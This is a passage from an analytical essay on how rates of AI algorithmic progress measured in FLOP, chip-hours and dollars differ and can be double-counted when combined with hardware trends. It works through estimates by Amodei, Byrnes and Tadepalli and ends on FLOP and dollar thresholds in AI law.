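So serving software can't improve by 3× a year indefinitely on one chip. It can still contribute to falling prices year after year, because each new model and each new chip starts with software that hasn't been fully optimized. When engineers improve that software and a provider passes on the saving, Gundlach and colleagues' method counts the lower price as a new data point.

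### When prices rise

When the cheapest price of a model rose, Gundlach and colleagues left out the new price, on the grounds that a cheap provider had usually just stopped offering an old model. That is reasonable for a measure of technology, but they kept price cuts that had equally little to do with technology, so the rule raises the estimated rate of price decline.

The price of running the record-holding model has also risen, by 3× to 18× a year depending on the benchmark, because the best models are larger and write much longer answers. On GPQA Diamond, the record score rose 48% faster on the logit scale than frontier models' price-adjusted scores. About a third of the apparent progress in the record score therefore coincided with higher spending.

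All the prices in *The Price of Progress* also predate the GPU shortage of 2026, when the rental price of a B200 almost tripled in six months. Extending the regression through those months while still dividing by a hardware index based on purchase prices would make the higher rents look like a slowdown in algorithmic progress.

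## How should each estimate be combined with hardware trends?

A rate of algorithmic progress gives a correct forecast only if it multiplies the growth of a budget in the same unit. Suppose a developer asks how many copies of an old model it could train with this year's resources:

copies = budget / cost of one copy

The budget and the cost can both be in FLOP, in chip-hours or in dollars, and the answer is the same. Effective compute grows as fast as this number does, so there are three correct ways to calculate its growth:

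- a FLOP-based rate times the growth in FLOP actually performed
- a rate based on time on a fixed chip times the growth in chip-hours of that chip
- a dollar-based rate times the growth in spending

A dollar-based rate already includes better hardware, so spending is the only thing left to multiply it by. The two-step model of Pilz and colleagues, written as a formula, shows why:

performance = f_a(f_h(spending))

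A dollar-based rate already includes improvements in both hardware price-performance (f_h) and algorithmic efficiency (f_a), so multiplying it by growth in FLOP counts the improvement in f_h twice.

The chip-hour method needs a conversion when the developer buys new chips. An hour of running a program on the new chip counts as the number of hours the old chip would take to do the same work. The ratio of the chips' peak speeds gives only a rough estimate of that number, because some programs speed up less than others on a new chip.

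### What a mismatch does over five years

Suppose that every year a developer's spending doubles, peak FLOP/s per dollar rises 1.3×, utilization rises 1.1× and the FLOP needed for a given performance fall by a factor of 3. The FLOP performed then grow 2.86× a year (2 × 1.3 × 1.1), and chip-hours, converted to hours on the original chip, grow 2.6× (2 × 1.3). The resources needed for a given performance fall each year by a factor of 3 in FLOP, 3.3 in chip-hours on the original chip and 4.29 in dollars.

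Each matched pair gives growth of 8.58× a year, or about 46,500× over five years. The table shows the error in the five-year total for every combination.

| Rate of progress | Times FLOP performed (2.86×) | Times chip-hours (2.6×) | Times spending (2×) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP (3×) | Correct | 1.6× too low | 6.0× too low |
| Time on a fixed chip (3.3×) | 1.6× too high | Correct | 3.7× too low |
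| Dollars (4.29×) | 6.0× too high | 3.7× too high | Correct |

At the rates measured for GPT-2, a forecaster who multiplied growth in training compute by the dollar rate (2.5× a year) instead of the FLOP rate (1.6–1.7× a year) would produce a forecast 7 to 9 times too high after five years.

### Gains that depend on scale

Even with matched units, the product can be misleading if algorithmic progress itself depends on how fast compute grows. Epoch AI cites experiments in which a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. At that rate, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by 2.6. If compute grew 4.2× a year, measured efficiency relative to the LSTM would rise about 1.8× a year even if no new algorithms were introduced.

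Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the well-known FLOP rate of about 3× a year is mostly an effect of this kind. One commenter doubts this because the data behind that rate include models of different sizes from the same years, which should in principle separate the effect of time from that of scale, although the two are strongly correlated. The LSTM experiments also stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the slope may differ for large models.

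A forecaster who extends the trends in compute and algorithmic progress unchanged doesn't need to know how much scaling contributed to algorithmic progress, because the past rate already includes that contribution. But a forecast in which compute growth slows or stops may need a lower rate of algorithmic progress too.

### When utilization falls and recovers

Byrnes also describes two ways to count a gain twice. In one, a company trains at 60% utilization and then buys more chips. Communication between the extra chips lowers utilization to 40%, and engineers improve the code until utilization returns to 60%. Their work made training on the larger cluster 1.5 times as fast, and the company might call this algorithmic progress.

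If the company doubled its number of chips and nothing else changed, it could do twice as much computation. The table shows four ways to record this increase.

| Method | Growth in compute | Algorithmic gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare FLOP performed at the start and the end | 2× | 1× | 2× |
| Count chip-hours, and record both the loss and the recovery | 2× | 0.67 × 1.5 = 1× | 2× |
| Count FLOP performed before the engineers' work, then add their gain | 1.33× | 1.5× | 2× |
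| Count FLOP performed at the end, then add the engineers' gain | 2× | 1.5× | 3× |

The last method is wrong because the FLOP performed doubled only because of the engineers. If the company repeated the cycle every year and recorded it this way, its total would be 7.6 times too high after five years.

Byrnes prefers to put the whole change under growth in compute, as in the top row. That suits a forecast, since published figures for training compute usually describe the FLOP a run performed. The third row is better for judging what the engineers contributed. Without their work, doubling the number of chips would have yielded only a third more computation.

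This mistake is easy to make because engineers time new code against old code on the cluster they have, which gives 1.5×. The offsetting loss happened earlier, when the company expanded, and may never appear in a list of improvements.

### When a new chip needs research

In Byrnes's other case, a company switches to a chip with a narrower number format. Its researchers work out how to train in that format without losing much performance, and the cost falls by a factor of 1.3. Byrnes would credit the hardware, because the company now has chips with more peak FLOP/s per dollar.

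To see how the gain appears in a hardware index, suppose the new chip rents for the same price as the old one and has the same peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, but is twice as fast at peak in 8-bit arithmetic. The research has no effect on the old chip.

| Method | Hardware gain | Gain from research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware index at 16 bits | 1× | 1.3× | 1.3× |
| Hardware index at the format in use | 2× | 0.65× | 1.3× |
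| Hardware index at the format in use, plus the reported saving | 2× | 1.3× | 2.6× |

The 0.65× in the middle row is the fall in utilization that comes with the higher 8-bit peak. An analyst who uses the index for the new format has to include it. Byrnes's choice to attribute 1.3× to hardware and nothing to research is also consistent, but in this example neither index of peak speed would equal 1.3×.

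Pilz and colleagues also count narrower number formats as hardware progress. But questions about total cost don't require separating hardware progress from algorithmic progress, because a dollar-based rate includes both.

### Amodei's estimate of 4× a year

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the pace of progress was "maybe ~4x/year". The figure is widely used, and many people have taken it as inside information about algorithms because of his position, but its unit is not entirely clear.

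Amodei's essay expresses progress in "compute multipliers". With a 2× multiplier, a company can spend $5 million instead of $10 million to train a model that solves 40% of a set of coding tasks. A multiplier can come from a better architecture or from running the model more efficiently on its hardware. Amodei adds that "New generations of hardware also have the same effect."

Amodei then cites a 2020 paper that put algorithmic progress at about 1.68× a year. This matches the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown found for image classifiers, so it is a FLOP rate. Amodei writes that progress has probably sped up since, and that the 1.68× figure "also doesn't take efficiency and hardware into account". His guess of 4× comes in the next sentence.

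Amodei's 4× a year seems to include gains from new chips, which would make it a dollar rate, though he never says so outright. Later in the essay, he describes the 4× as a fall in the cost curve and uses it to argue that DeepSeek-V3's training cost was not very surprising. If so, removing a 30% yearly gain in hardware price-performance leaves about 3.1× a year for everything else.

Byrnes thinks 4× a year is far too high for algorithms alone. It would compound to about 16,000× over seven years, while Byrnes guesses that better learning algorithms, apart from the Transformer, have contributed perhaps 10× since 2018. Commenters replied that Amodei was describing the current rate, not a seven-year average, and that the figure might include better data. Byrnes partly accepted the first point but still thinks Amodei's essay implies at least 3,000×. Amodei mentions occasional multipliers of about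 10×, and three of those would multiply to 1,000×. Byrnes suspects that double counting explains much of the rest, but admits to being confused and having no experience training language models.

Whether Byrnes's two cases are errors depends on the unit. If the 4× is a dollar rate, it should include the 1.3× saving from a new chip and format. It shouldn't include the 1.5× from restored utilization, because each model costs the same as before the company expanded. Amodei uses the 4× to compare training bills and doesn't multiply it by growth in compute. A reader who multiplied the two would count hardware twice and, if hardware improves by 30% a year, overestimate the combined gain by a factor of 3.7 after five years.

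The text doesn't say whether better data counts as a multiplier, how long the rate of progress had been 4×, or whether Anthropic subtracts the utilization it loses on larger clusters. Epoch AI treats its estimates as support for Amodei's, but Epoch's are in training FLOP, so similar numbers may not mean the same rate of progress.

### A forecast that pools different units

Averaging estimates can also mix units. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether AI systems doing AI research could make progress accelerate on its own, with no growth in chips or human staff. In the model, AI must take over new research tasks fast enough and must also become efficient fast enough at the tasks it can already do. The efficiency condition is

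growth in efficiency / growth in research input > 1

Tadepalli measures research input and efficiency as yearly changes in their natural logarithms. Research input grows by 0.86, based on staff numbers at leading AI companies, and efficiency grows by 0.92. The ratio of efficiency growth to input growth is 1.07, barely above the threshold. When Tadepalli varies all the parameters in a simulation, acceleration occurs in 49% of draws. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other parameters together.

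The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates.

| Estimate | What it measures | Log rate | Yearly factor | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight prices on GPQA Diamond | Price of use, less a hardware trend | 1.17 | 3.2× | 1/2 |
| Language models, 2012–2023 | Training FLOP | 0.99 | 2.7× | 1/6 |
| Image classifiers | Training FLOP | 0.92 | 2.5× | 1/6 |
| Language-model innovations whose gains don't depend on scale | Training FLOP | 0.09 | 1.1× | 1/6 |

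Tadepalli gives the most weight to the price estimate from Gundlach and colleagues because the model concerns the cost of running AI researchers, not of training them. But that estimate is based on a small set of open-weight models over a short period. The other three cover about a decade, measure FLOP directly and hold performance fixed by design, so Tadepalli uses them as a check.

If the stock of chips is held fixed, the ideal measure is the work done per chip-hour on those chips. None of the four rates measures this, because the FLOP rates omit faster execution and the price rate still includes changes in rents and margins. The average is right only if these errors cancel.

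The ratio depends heavily on the weights. It would be 1.36 with the price estimate alone and 0.78 with equal weights on only the three FLOP estimates. It exceeds 1 only if the price estimate gets more than about 38% of the weight. Even with Tadepalli's weights, the ratio would fall to 0.85 if the price rate were lowered from 3.2× to 2.2× a year to allow for a plausible fall in margins.

Pooling also assumes that training efficiency is a guide to inference efficiency. Tadepalli notes that the price rate is close to the main FLOP rate for language models and concludes that the two kinds of measurement agree, but this could be a coincidence. Distillation shifts compute from inference to training, and a company with a fixed stock of chips might not be able to keep shifting it at the same pace.

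The simulation understates how much the sources disagree. It sets its spread by averaging the uncertainty within each source, which gives a 95% range of 0.42 to 2.02 for the efficiency rate. The lowest estimate, 0.09, is far outside that range although it has a sixth of the weight. Drawing from the four sources separately would have kept it among the possible values. Tadepalli also acknowledges that the growth rates come from different periods. The staff growth rate is mostly from late 2022 onward, the price data start in April 2024, and two of the FLOP estimates start in 2012.

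Tadepalli matches units when estimating how much of AI's growing ability to do long tasks comes from software. Both rates are in FLOP: algorithmic progress is 1.27 a year in natural logarithms, and training compute grows 4.5× a year, or 1.50 on the same scale. Software's share is 1.27 / (1.27 + 1.50), or 46%. Using a dollar-based rate of algorithmic progress instead would have credited software with some of the hardware gains.

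### Which unit suits which question?

| Question | Unit | Main thing to watch |
|---|---|---|
| How much progress comes from ideas and how much from engineering? | FLOP and chip-hours, side by side | Arithmetic that the usual count omits |
| What can a fixed stock of chips do? | Chip-hours on those chips | The ceiling on utilization |
| Who can afford a capability? | Dollars, at the price each buyer pays | Rents, margins and unequal access |
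| How much does AI speed up AI research? | Chip-hours per experiment, plus researchers' time | Savings that leave FLOP unchanged |

Dividing the gain in time on a fixed chip by the gain in FLOP leaves the part due to faster execution. This separates engineering from ideas less cleanly when an idea's value depends on the hardware. Early Transformers could in principle handle very long texts, but Byrnes points out that their memory demands would have brought utilization close to zero. Later forms of attention needed much less memory, and a FLOP count would miss most of their value even though they changed the model's design and not just its code.

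A government that wants to know what a rival could train on its existing chips should count both FLOP savings and better utilization. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* reports that utilization can be as low as 10–20% for less-optimized work. Raising utilization from 15% to 45% would triple what the chips can do, the same gain as a year of algorithmic progress at 3× per year, but the rival can make that gain only once.

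A small laboratory may not get the average dollar rate. Pilz and colleagues note that the largest developers keep many of their algorithms secret, and that those with their own chips probably pay less for computing. For someone who can download a model's parameters or pay a company to use it, the price of use is a better measure than the cost of training.

**AI research.** OpenAI said in its summary of the AlexNet study that greater efficiency lets researchers run more experiments with the same time and money, somewhat as extra compute would. Chip-hours measure this benefit better than FLOP, because an AI-written kernel that shortens every experiment by 10% speeds up research but may not change the FLOP count. Having AI write the kernel also saves engineers' time, which doesn't appear in FLOP, chip-hours or the rental bill, so an analyst has to count it separately.

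**Legal thresholds.** A threshold in FLOP and one in dollars respond differently to the same improvement. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the European Commission (2025) tells developers to count every operation equally, whatever its precision. California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which the governor vetoed, would have applied to newly trained models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and also cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s at 40% utilization and $2 per GPU-hour would cost about $167 million. If a narrower number format doubled its speed, the cost would fall to $83 million and the California rule would no longer cover the run, but the EU rule still would. If the rent then rose to $2.74, the run would cost $114 million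 and the California rule would cover it again. Halving the FLOP instead would put the run below California's limit on operations, whatever the rent. According to Inside Global Tech, a state agency could have adjusted that limit from 2027 but not the dollar limit, which the bill tied to inflation. The EU's act provides for updates to its threshold, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) recommends using it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because no fixed number of FLOP can keep corresponding to the same capability as algorithms improve.
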